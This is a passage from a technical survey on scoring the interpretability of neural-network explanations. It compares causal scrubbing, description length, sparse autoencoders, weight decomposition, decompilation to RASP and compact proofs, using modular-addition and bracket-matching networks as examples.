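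Tests based on causal abstraction can include changes that should alter the answer. In the three-number example, (8, 0, 4) gives "true" only because of its first number. If A received its activity from (1, 0, 4) instead, the answer should become "false" according to the explanation, and a researcher could check this. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it makes only swaps that should preserve the network's behaviour. It also doesn't compare the network's outputs with those of the interpretation.

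Causal scrubbing tests claims that something is irrelevant much better than claims that something matters. If an explanation includes a node that the network doesn't use, scrubbing restricts the swaps at that node unnecessarily, but the loss doesn't rise. When a reader of *Causal scrubbing* suggested adding swaps that should change the behaviour, one of its authors replied that this might be a good idea. But he worried that such swaps could put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where even a correct explanation might fail.

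### A threshold for comparing sizes

The score evaluates an explanation, and it can't rank networks by how interpretable their algorithms are because every network has an explanation that scores 100%. The explanation "the whole network matters" allows no swaps that would hurt performance, whether the network uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a table of memorised answers. Researchers can still use the score to set a minimum level of faithfulness, then compare the sizes of explanations that meet it.

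As with circuits, counting nodes isn't enough to measure an explanation's size, because the one-node explanation would always be the smallest. The size also has to include whatever the explanation leaves unexplained inside each node.

The same percentage threshold may also not be equally strict for both networks. For a loss as low as the modulo-113 network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the right answer's logit must exceed the average wrong one by about 20 or more, so shuffling the labels would give a baseline loss of at least about 20. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 4.7, which would count as recovering at least 76% of the performance. A less confident network with the same accuracy would have a lower baseline, so the same guess would recover less. It is safer to set the threshold as a scrubbed loss, or to use the uniform guess as the baseline for both networks.

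If an explanation refers only to the numbers a and b, researchers can make the same swaps in every encoding. But an explanation of a binary network may refer to single digits, so scrubbing can combine digits from different numbers. For example, the first five digits of 58 (111010) and the last digit of 1 (000001) give 111011, which is 59, an input the network never received in training. The scrubbed loss might then rise even if the explanation is correct. A network with one token per number doesn't have this problem, because each swap replaces the whole number. To compare the two networks fairly, a researcher would have to exclude swaps that produce invalid numbers.

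## The number of bits needed to state an explanation

Description length measures the whole explanation in bits, so a complicated part adds more bits than a simple one, whereas a node count ignores this difference. It also measures the explanation's mistakes in bits, which puts brevity and faithfulness on the same scale. The idea comes from the *minimum description length* principle in statistics, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

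### A message in two parts

Imagine a sender who has studied a trained network and wants to tell a receiver exactly what it does. The sender transmits an explanation, followed by corrections for every case the explanation gets wrong. This is a *two-part code*, and its length is

L(total) = L(explanation) + L(corrections, given the explanation).

Specifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so each answer in addition modulo 59 takes 5.88 bits. A sender with no explanation must send a lookup table of all 3,481 answers, which takes about 20,500 bits. Stating that a + b equals b + a cuts the table to 1,770 entries, or about 10,400 bits.

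Suppose the sender explains Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network by describing one of its circles. The network got 32.8% of questions right with one circle, so about 2,340 answers need correcting. Marking which answers are wrong takes about 3,200 bits, and each correction takes 5.86 bits to pick the right answer from the other 58, for a total of roughly 16,900 bits. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, and marking and correcting the wrong answers takes about 3,200 bits in total. Naming the two extra circles takes 7 bits, and describing them takes perhaps a few dozen more, but including them shortens the whole message by over 13,000 bits.

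The second term charges the one-circle explanation for what it leaves out, so explanations with different levels of faithfulness can compete directly.

The result depends on what the sender has to correct. If the sender has to correct only the network's answers, "the network adds modulo 59" takes a few dozen bits and needs no corrections for any network with perfect accuracy, whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations of networks and distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, which concerns the outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which concerns the steps in between. The paper's own requirement is stricter still, because the receiver must be able to use the explanation to rebuild what each explained part of the network computes, to within a chosen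 tolerance.

Correcting the logits instead of the answers is enough to distinguish the clock explanation from the pizza explanation. If an explanation accounts for a fraction R² of the variance in a set of numbers, and its errors are independent and normally distributed, it saves ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per number. For one circle of the constant-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance, which saves 1 bit per logit. The pizza formula explained about 99%, which saves 3.3 bits. With 59 logits for each of 3,481 questions, there are 205,379 logits, so the pizza formula needs about 477,000 fewer bits of corrections. Its extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, would take well under 100 bits to write down.

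### The clock in bits

Frequencies k and 59 − k give the same cosine, and frequency 0 is constant, so a network that adds modulo 59 has 29 different frequencies available. There are 23,751 ways to choose four of them, so naming one choice takes about 15 bits. These bits only name the frequencies and don't yet explain anything, so they can't be fairly compared with the lookup table's 20,500 bits.

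The sender also has to state the number of frequencies, the amplitude and phase of each cosine (its height and how far it is shifted), and the formula itself. If the formula has 30 symbols from an alphabet of 32, stating it takes 150 bits.

All of this describes only the logits. An explanation of the MLP layer must also cover its 512 units. If we assume for simplicity that each unit responds to one of the four frequencies, with its own amplitude and phase, the total number of bits depends heavily on how precisely the sender states the amplitudes and phases.

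| Part of the explanation | 4 bits per number | 8 bits per number | 32 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many frequencies, and which ones | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| The formula | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Amplitude and phase of four cosines | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| Total for the logits | 201 | 233 | 425 |
| Frequency, amplitude and phase of 512 units | 5,120 | 9,216 | 33,792 |
| Total with the units | 5,321 | 9,449 | 34,217 |

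At 8 bits per number, the full explanation is less than half as long as the lookup table. At 32 bits, a common format for storing weights, the explanation of the same network is longer than the table.

Rounding an explanation's numbers to fewer bits shortens the explanation but makes it less accurate, so the corrections take more bits. The best precision minimizes the total length of the explanation and its corrections. A comparison of two explanations should therefore use the best precision for each, or at least choose both precisions by the same rule.

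The table also shows a weakness in adding the two terms. By the formula above, any detail that reduces the unexplained variance in the logits by 1% shortens the total by about 1,500 bits, more than six times the length of the whole clock formula. The explanation with the shortest total would probably be cluttered with descriptions of small irregularities. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the shortest explanation that reaches it. Statisticians usually can't separate the terms like this because their data contain noise of unknown size, but a researcher can inspect everything a network does. In practice, description length then works like circuit size at a fixed loss, but is measured in bits instead of edges.

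### Dictionaries of features

For a language model, nobody knows the right formula in advance, so researchers train a second system, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find a short description. It rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually judge it by how few features are active at once.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for counting bits instead. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each active feature's strength takes B bits, one vector costs at most about

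L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

One published dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 numbers of the original vector at the same precision. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that exactly one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the length of that description as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by 7 where the formula adds it. With the lower figure, the 25,000-feature dictionary still gives the shortest description, but by a smaller margin.

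The comparison with the original vector also favors the dictionary, as the paper acknowledges, because the dictionary recovers only 93% of the variance. In theory, a code with the same error would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits for each of the 768 numbers, or 1,473 bits. Both this figure and the dictionary's 1,405 bits are upper bounds, so it's unclear whether the dictionary saves any bits. Its main advantage may be that people can study its features one at a time.

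Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance for the error, train several dictionaries that meet it, round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the dictionary with the shortest code. They tried this on images of handwritten digits, where about 5 bits per active feature was enough. Dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while very sparse ones learned whole digits that were much like copies of the training images. The shortest code came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

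Counting bits can also favor a less sparse dictionary. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active 10% of the time, independently. A dictionary could store A and B, or it could store "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option is sparser, with 0.19 active features on average instead of 0.20, but it takes 0.954 bits to transmit which features are active, compared with 0.938 for the first. If A and B almost always occurred together, the separate entry for "both" would save bits. For example, if both were active 9% of the time, the second option would take only 0.60 bits.

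These totals omit the dictionary. That's reasonable for a language model, because the sender transmits the dictionary once and then uses it for millions of tokens. But the modular addition task has only 3,481 inputs, and a dictionary of 100 features with 128 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, takes 102,400 bits, five times as many as the lookup table. For a small network, a score that leaves out the dictionary could therefore favor an explanation that puts all its complexity there.

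### Pieces of the weights

A feature describes the result of a computation, so even a very short list of features doesn't show how the network produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides up the network's weights instead. Its method looks for simple components that add up to the weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Simplicity here means low *rank*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A rank-one matrix responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction, so a 128 × 128 matrix of rank one takes 256 numbers to state instead of 16,384. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

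In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one *subcomponents*, of which 9,972 were in use. A token position needed 205 subcomponents on average, about 2% of those in use.

At log₂ 9,972 = 13.3 bits each, naming 205 subcomponents takes about 2,700 bits. Stating what they contain takes far more, because each one consists of at least 1,536 numbers. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that work together, they use a score that counts both costs. Each use of a group costs

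log₂ k + α × r,

where k is the number of groups and r is the group's rank. The first term pays for naming the group, and the second pays for reading its contents. The constant α sets how much a unit of rank costs in bits, and they did not tune it carefully. They mostly analysed individual subcomponents, so it matters little for their findings, but it would matter a great deal for a ranking.

The number of bits also depends on how precisely the numbers in each subcomponent are stated. An error in a subcomponent does damage every time the network uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones need more bits. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. A training penalty based on this reasoning favors splitting up subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs.

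A worthless decomposition can easily achieve a low count. For instance, one could create a separate component for every input, each reproducing the network's output on that input alone. Every explanation would then use exactly one component, but the full set would just be a lookup table. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay almost unchanged when the unneeded components are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination.

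The resulting decomposition only partly meets this standard. A 20-step adversarial search changed the predictions by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no change, while a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The figure of 205 therefore describes an approximation to the model, and a fair comparison with another network would have to use an equally good approximation.

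Bushnaq and colleagues add the more basic caveat that the length of the parameters is "merely a proxy measure". They want short descriptions of the computation, which includes the non-linear steps between the weights, but they have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. In the pizza network, for example, someone could write down all the weights of the 44 hidden units that serve one circle without noticing that the units together double an angle. Noticing this makes the description of the computation much shorter but doesn't change the length of the weights.

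### A bound on the length of the explanation

The methods so far measure a decomposition of the network, which isn't yet an explanation in terms a person would use. Gauderis and colleagues connect the two with *compositional description length*, which has three parts:

L(wiring) + L(what each component computes) + L(how to interpret the components).

They prove that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than this sum. This holds because a receiver who has the components, the wiring and the rules for interpreting them can work out the explanation without being sent anything else.

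The first two terms trade off against each other. Splitting a complicated component into simple ones means the components take fewer bits to describe, but the connections between them take more. Neither term depends on human judgement, so a researcher can search for the best balance automatically. Shortening the description of the decomposition lowers the bound as long as the third term grows by less than the number of bits saved.

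Like a circuit count, the sum is only an upper bound, so the network with the lower sum may not have the shorter explanation. Hadad and colleagues could sometimes settle this for small circuits, but no similar method works for descriptions in general, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible output.

### The length depends on the language

The number of bits in an explanation depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can decide which network has the shorter explanation. The clock formula took 150 bits in an alphabet that includes a symbol for the cosine. Without that symbol, the sender would first have to define the cosine, perhaps as a series, which could easily double the length. The explanation of a binary network that adds by carrying digits would be shorter in a language with operations on binary digits than in one built around trigonometry.

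The standard reply relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Write K_U(x) for this length in a general-purpose programming language U. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two such languages, U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

This holds because a program in U can consist of an interpreter for V followed by a program in V. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. A difference of a few thousand bits is negligible for objects that take billions of bits to describe.

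Explanations of small networks aren't that long. The clock formula takes a few hundred bits, and an interpreter for a practical programming language takes many thousands, so the theorem almost never determines which of two formulas is shorter. If the interpreters in the two directions have lengths c₁ and c₂, a difference between two networks' explanation lengths is certain to keep its sign in the other language only if it is larger than c₁ + c₂. The 477,000-bit gap between the clock and pizza formulas' corrections would probably keep its sign, but a 50-bit gap between two formulas might not.

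For example, a network that does modular multiplication by adding exponents relies on a particular rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 58. If the sender has no name for this rearrangement, specifying it among the 58! possibilities takes about 260 bits. If the sender and receiver already share the concept of "powers of" a number, the sender needs only 6 bits to choose the number 2, plus a short rule.

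Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for these explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Learned dictionaries don't supply a natural vocabulary because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not a unique way to break down the network's activity. Decomposing the weights has a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with different seeds and matched each of the vectors that make up the subcomponents with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 is identical and unoptimised vectors scored 0.13.

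Researchers can partly address this problem by fixing the language, including its built-in operations, before they analyse either network. They can also repeat the count in a second language chosen to favour the network whose explanation took more bits in the first. If the order changes, the difference was too small for this measure to detect. Fixing the language still does not settle whether to count the bits needed to describe an encoder that supplies part of the explanation.

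### Whether shorter explanations are easier to understand

Description length measures how much a reader has to store, but not how much work the explanation takes to use. The lookup table for addition modulo 59 is almost 90 times as long as the clock formula, yet a person can use the table in seconds, while the formula requires computing hundreds of cosines for each answer. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them poor models of people.

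Compression can also make text harder to read, as when a compressed file is opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call *independent additivity*. A reader should be able to understand each feature separately, and understanding several together should require nothing more. Without this condition, a reader with 25,000 features would have more than 300 million pairs to check for interactions.

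The compositional framework separates the two issues by splitting the total into a structural cost and an alignment cost. The structural cost covers the wiring and the components, and is the same for every reader. The alignment cost is the difficulty of relating the components to concepts a particular reader already has. For example, "rotate by this angle" is easy to explain to someone who knows trigonometry, but it may be the hardest part of the explanation for someone who doesn't.

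Shortening the decomposition then improves the explanation only if

decrease in structural cost ≥ increase in alignment cost.

A new decomposition that saves 1,000 bits of structure but needs 1,500 more bits to interpret its components is worse overall. Gauderis and colleagues show that this can't happen if the code always gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that are easier to interpret. But to design such a code, a researcher has to know what readers find easy to interpret, and description length was attractive partly because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

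They suggest basing the code on existing beliefs about what is interpretable, such as a preference for sparse or hierarchical structure. This relies on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. The conjecture is plausible for networks that solve mathematical tasks, since the clock algorithm uses mathematics that people already knew. It is less certain for the networks with looping three-dimensional embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

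The case for brevity in the philosophy of science is different, and it may not help here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compile a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one of the most important, along with predicting new data and being *hard to vary*. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it can't increase

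log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

With the sign reversed, this is the length of a two-part code, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit shortens the total message. If they are right, a short and accurate explanation of a network is more likely to describe its real algorithm, which is a good reason to prefer it over other explanations of the same network. But a network with a short explanation isn't necessarily easier to understand than one with a long explanation, because both explanations may be true.

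Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish three kinds of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its length in bits, and the third kind is the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the pizza algorithm, the step that doubles the angle counts as one thing for parsimony. Stating it in bits could require the weights of 44 units, while the shortest program might need only a short formula. They define conciseness relative to what the reader already knows, called the background theory, and they regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

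Experiments could partly test whether shorter explanations are easier to understand. A researcher could give people explanations of different lengths and ask them to predict how a network's logits change after an ablation, which would require some knowledge of the algorithm. Until someone measures how well an explanation's length in bits predicts people's accuracy, the link between brevity and understanding is based mainly on researchers' own impressions, such as the finding that the shortest code for handwritten digits used features that look like strokes.

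### Compressing the weights directly

All the lengths above depend partly on how clever the analyst was, so a useful control is to compress the trained weights without trying to explain them. A researcher rounds the weights as coarsely as possible while keeping the loss below a target, runs the same compression program on every network, and compares the file sizes. This takes minutes, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone knows about the clock algorithm.

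The files will be much larger than the explanations. A one-layer transformer like the ones Zhong and colleagues trained has about 212,000 weights, which take 6.8 million bits at full precision. Even at one bit per weight, the file would be ten times as long as the lookup table. Part of the file encodes arbitrary choices, such as the order of the 512 MLP units. Reordering them doesn't change what the network computes, but storing one particular order takes about 3,900 bits. These extra bits mostly cancel out in comparisons between networks with the same architecture.

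Suppose explaining a one-hot network takes 250 bits and explaining a binary network takes 5,000, but their weights compress to about the same size. The gap might then reflect how long researchers have spent on each kind of network. If instead the binary network's weights compress much less, it becomes more likely that its algorithm really is more complicated. The comparison has to account for the embedding table, which has 7,552 weights in the one-hot network and 768 in the binary one.

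However, a compressor detects only certain kinds of pattern. One that searches for repeated strings won't detect that an embedding table is made of circles, but one that searches for low-rank matrices will find some of this structure. With five circles, the one-hot table has rank ten, so 1,870 numbers can replace the original 7,552. Neither program would detect the cosines, and a network can have a very regular algorithm that no standard compressor detects. Similar file sizes are therefore weak evidence that two algorithms are equally simple, but they are a good reason to keep looking for a shorter explanation of the network that seems more complicated.

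## Extracting a program from a network and counting its lines

The length of an explanation depends partly on who wrote it, and having software write the explanation can reduce this dependence. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a mostly automatic method for turning a trained transformer into a short program. The number of lines in the program is a simple score, and fewer lines suggest a more interpretable algorithm.

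### A programming language for transformers

RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. Huang and colleagues use their own version, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"). Every program starts with two one-hot variables, `token` for the token at each position and `pos` for the position itself. The program builds new variables from these with four operations.

- `select` gives each pair of positions a score, like the matching step in attention. If q is a variable's value at the current position and k is a value at the same or an earlier position, the score is qᵀAk, where the matrix A is part of the program.
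- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of a variable over all positions so far. Without any scores, the weights are equal.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The function can be anything.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce logits.

The last line adds up the logits and turns them into a prediction.

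### From weights to a short program

The first step is an exact translation. The vector at each position in a transformer is a sum of contributions from different paths through the network, and the translation gives each path its own variable. In the first layer, for example, each vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so an attention head's matching score splits into four parts (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position). Each part becomes one `select` line. The translation multiplies the embeddings and the head's weights together to get the matrix A, whose rows and columns correspond to human-readable tokens or positions instead of the network's internal dimensions.

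A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program: four `select`, two `aggregate`, one `element_wise_op`, five `project`, and the prediction. Deeper networks produce far longer programs because each layer can combine all the variables from earlier layers.

Huang and colleagues prove that the translated program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that the division in the network's *layer normalisation* can be replaced with multiplication by a learned constant. Their networks follow the design of GPT-2, where layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation before each layer. The division mixes the contributions together, so the method replaces it. If the replacement changes the network's outputs too much, the method fails.

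The second step, causal pruning, works much like the circuit searches described earlier. It penalises each connection kept and replaces those removed with Li and Janson's optimised constants. To avoid writing out millions of lines, it first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then individual paths, and finally individual `select` lines.

The third step replaces the learned matrices and functions, where possible, with simple ones from a library, called *primitives*. One primitive matrix matches identical tokens, and another matches each position with the one before it. One primitive function leaves its input unchanged, and another keeps only the largest entry. When no primitive works for a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. A person has to interpret the remaining functions by looking at examples of their inputs and outputs.

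Huang and colleagues check that the program still describes the network by measuring *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They compare the program's predictions with the network's rather than with the correct answers, so the program has to reproduce the network's mistakes. They prune each network many times with different penalties, and decompilation succeeds if at least one program reaches a match accuracy of 90%. They then select the shortest program that does.

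This threshold is stricter for longer outputs. A program that outputs one letter needs to agree with the network on 90% of letters, but one that outputs 50 tokens has to agree on about 99.8% of them if its disagreements are independent. The required agreement per token could therefore depend on how the output is encoded.

### Two programs, line by line

One of the simplest programs has three lines and finds the most frequent letter in a string. The first line averages the one-hot tokens, which gives each letter's share of the input. For "banana", with a marker at each end, the shares are 3/8 for *a*, 2/8 for *n* and 1/8 for *b*. The second line uses each letter's share as its logit and ignores the markers. The third turns the logits into probabilities, and *a* gets the highest.

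Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. At each step, the network has to decide which symbols could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket, or the end of the sequence. Huang and colleagues extracted a program with four lines:

1. The first line, an `aggregate` without any scores, averages the tokens, as before. After a start marker and the brackets "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The start marker always appears exactly once, so its share shows how much one token is worth. Here the opening brackets exceed the closing ones by 1/4, which is one token, so the current depth is 1.
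2. The second line, an `element_wise_op`, applies a learned function to these shares. The sample inputs and outputs show that it allows an opening bracket if the excess is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket if there is any excess, and the end of the sequence if there is none. After "((((", the excess is 4/5 and the start marker's share is 1/5, so another opening bracket is not allowed.
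3. The third line, a `project`, uses the function's three outputs as logits without changing them.
4. The last line turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, because several symbols may be allowed at once.

The program and the network agree on 99% of inputs.

### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. They call a network *length-generalising* if it is at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

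Eight of the algorithmic tasks had networks that generalised to longer inputs. In the main comparison, the method decompiled all of these networks and none of the others. For the formal languages, it decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the three that didn't. The networks that generalised often contained short RASP programs, which supports an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with such programs.

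The most striking reduction was on the most-frequent-letter task, where a one-layer network translated into 56 lines and a four-layer network into 16,201,616, but pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. The starting lengths depend only on the number of layers and heads, so networks with random weights would start at the same lengths. The size of the reduction is therefore weak evidence of what the networks learned. The equivalence of the final programs is more informative, because the networks differed so much in depth.

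The link between generalisation and decompilation comes partly from how the test works. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the network fails, and the network's errors there may follow no simple rule. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When a program only had to match the network on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. Match accuracy for the other three stayed near zero, so their algorithms seem to be complicated even on inputs the networks handle well.

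### Variation across seeds and architectures

For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks that differed only in their seed.

| Task | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
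| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse, no token repeated | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The interleaved task and reverse copying show that the method can decompile some networks that don't generalise. Whether it can decompile a network also depends on training time. In one copying run, the network was 99.9% accurate on the training lengths at step 1,400, but the method could decompile only the final version.

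The ten networks for the most frequent letter had seven different pruned circuits, which all became the same program. D-RASP doesn't record which head or layer performs an operation, so comparing programs, unlike comparing circuits directly, ignores some differences that are irrelevant to the algorithm. Repeated pruning of the same network was also fairly consistent. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that reached the threshold gave the same program.

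Different architectures can give very different line counts. On the interleaved task, a network with four layers and one head gave a seven-line program with a match accuracy of 97%. A network with two layers and two heads gave a program of at least 19 lines, whose match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% once primitives replaced some of its learned parts. This put the finished program below the threshold, so anyone ranking programs by line count should check match accuracy again after the last step.

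The programs for the bracket networks also varied in length, with nine lines for depth 2, four for depth 4 and 14 for depth 12. The depth 2 task is hardly more complicated than depth 4, but its network gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and the extra lines handle the unbalanced counts. The networks also had different architectures, so it isn't clear whether architecture or chance caused the difference. Either could easily also explain a gap of nine lines to four between two encodings.

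### When there is no score

If the method fails on a network, it gives no line count. Comparing only the networks where it succeeds may be misleading, since on the counting task the comparison would rest on one network out of ten. It would be better to report the share of seeds where the method succeeds alongside the line counts.

A failed extraction also doesn't prove that the algorithm is complicated. The five formal-language networks that generalised but couldn't be decompiled all failed because of layer normalisation. One was the network for brackets of depth 3. The method had extracted similar algorithms for depths 2, 4 and 12, so this network may well have learned one too. Huang and colleagues accept that the method may sometimes miss a short program, although they think this is uncommon. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has no layer normalisation, so this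 problem wouldn't arise there.

### What one line can hide

The method depends less on a researcher's insight than most of the explanations discussed so far do. Huang and colleagues chose the library and set the 90% threshold by common sense, but they used the same settings for every network. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could run the method on a copying network and get a program that works like an induction head.

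However, much of the complexity can remain inside the lines. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The sorting program has five lines, but the first contains a learned matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or at least 22,500 entries. People can see that the largest entries pair each number with slightly larger ones, but the line count would be the same without any pattern.

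Two programs extracted from the same network at different points in training illustrate the problem. The network copies sequences without repeated pairs. Both programs have nine lines, but Huang and colleagues consider the earlier one simpler. It finds the right place to copy from by adding two simple matching scores. The later one combines three tokens into a single variable with a separate entry for every possible triple, which is thousands of entries.

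Complexity hidden inside a single line would be a serious problem for modular addition, which wasn't tested. With one token per number, the pizza algorithm fits the same four lines as the bracket program. The first line averages the tokens for a and b, the second applies a function to the average, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. That function contains all the trigonometry, and no primitive in the library could replace it. A network that had memorised all 3,481 answers could have the same four lines, with a lookup table as its function. Adding the number of bits needed to state each matrix and function would distinguish the two networks, but the score would then be a description length instead of a line count.

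### Tokens and positions as the starting point

Every language makes some explanations shorter than others, and D-RASP's choice of starting variables matters most for comparing encodings. A one-hot network receives its numbers in the form that `token` provides, but a binary network receives single digits, so its program must first use `pos` to tell them apart.

A binary network could do this in one extra line. A `select` line would give the six digits of each number weights in proportion to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. These weights total 126 for the two numbers, so the weighted share of 1s is (a+b)/126. The next line only has to recover the sum from this share and subtract 59 if necessary. The whole program has five lines and the one-hot program has four, but the one-hot program's function has to handle 1,770 pairs of numbers, while the binary program's function handles only the 117 possible sums.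 The line count would therefore rank the one-hot network first, although most people would probably find the binary program easier to understand. Trained networks may not learn either program, but the example shows that the count can favour an encoding for reasons unrelated to how easy the algorithm is to understand.

D-RASP has no starting variable for circle inputs, which are pairs of coordinates rather than tokens. A researcher could treat each of the 59 points as a token whose embedding is fixed at its coordinates. The translation would then absorb the coordinates into the program's matrices, as it does with a learned embedding, and the program could have the same four lines as a one-hot network's. The line count wouldn't show that the one-hot network had to learn the circle while the other network received it as input.

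An earlier method shows a similar bias in practice. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. For each task, they searched for the smallest perfectly accurate network and simplified its weights. They then clustered its internal states, labelled the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searched for short formulas for how the state changes.

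The method produced perfectly accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks. One of these programs adds binary numbers by carrying digits. The method failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, even though every network in the benchmark had learned its task perfectly. This may be because its formula search is guaranteed to find an exact formula for a function of bits, but not for a non-linear function of whole numbers. If so, a base-3 network might carry digits in much the same way as a binary one and still yield no program.

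Michaud and colleagues' method also failed on the task of finding the more frequent of two numbers, because the recurrent networks stored that information as a continuous quantity instead of distinct states. In D-RASP, the same kind of task takes three lines, since averaging is a basic operation. Michaud and colleagues' method did extract a program for binary addition, but Huang and colleagues couldn't extract one, and their best transformer for the task was only 50% accurate even on the training lengths.

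## Proofs of accuracy and how short they can be made

Unlike a line count, the amount of computation needed to check a proof reflects the size of the tables inside an explanation, because a computer has to work through every entry the proof relies on. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this measure to assess explanations. Running a small network on every possible input gives its accuracy, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation.

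### A general argument and a computation

Their theorems all have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the right answer, and f is 1 if the network's output is right and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the network's accuracy over all inputs, and b is a lower bound on it. The same template works for other scores, such as the loss.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns b. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights, C never returns more than the true accuracy. People write Q once for each architecture, and a computer runs C for each network.

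Because Q covers all possible weights, a false explanation can't lead to a false guarantee. Suppose C relies on the idea that a network attends mostly to large numbers. For a network that attends to small ones, C would return a bound that is low but still true. Causal scrubbing doesn't have this safeguard, since errors that cancel can give a false explanation a perfect score.

Gross and colleagues score each proof on its length, which they estimate from the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C, and on the tightness of its bound, which is b divided by the true accuracy. It's easy to do well on only one of these. Proving an accuracy of at least zero takes no computation, and running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound.

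The proof length excludes Q, on the grounds that the weights take up far more space than any reasonable Q. But a human reader may spend most of their effort following Q. Excluding it also means that someone could make a proof count as short by using Q to prove a long theorem about one specific set of weights, leaving C almost nothing to compute. The operation count is therefore a sensible measure only if Q is short and general. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so a complete guarantee would need to bound the rounding errors too.

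### The largest of four numbers

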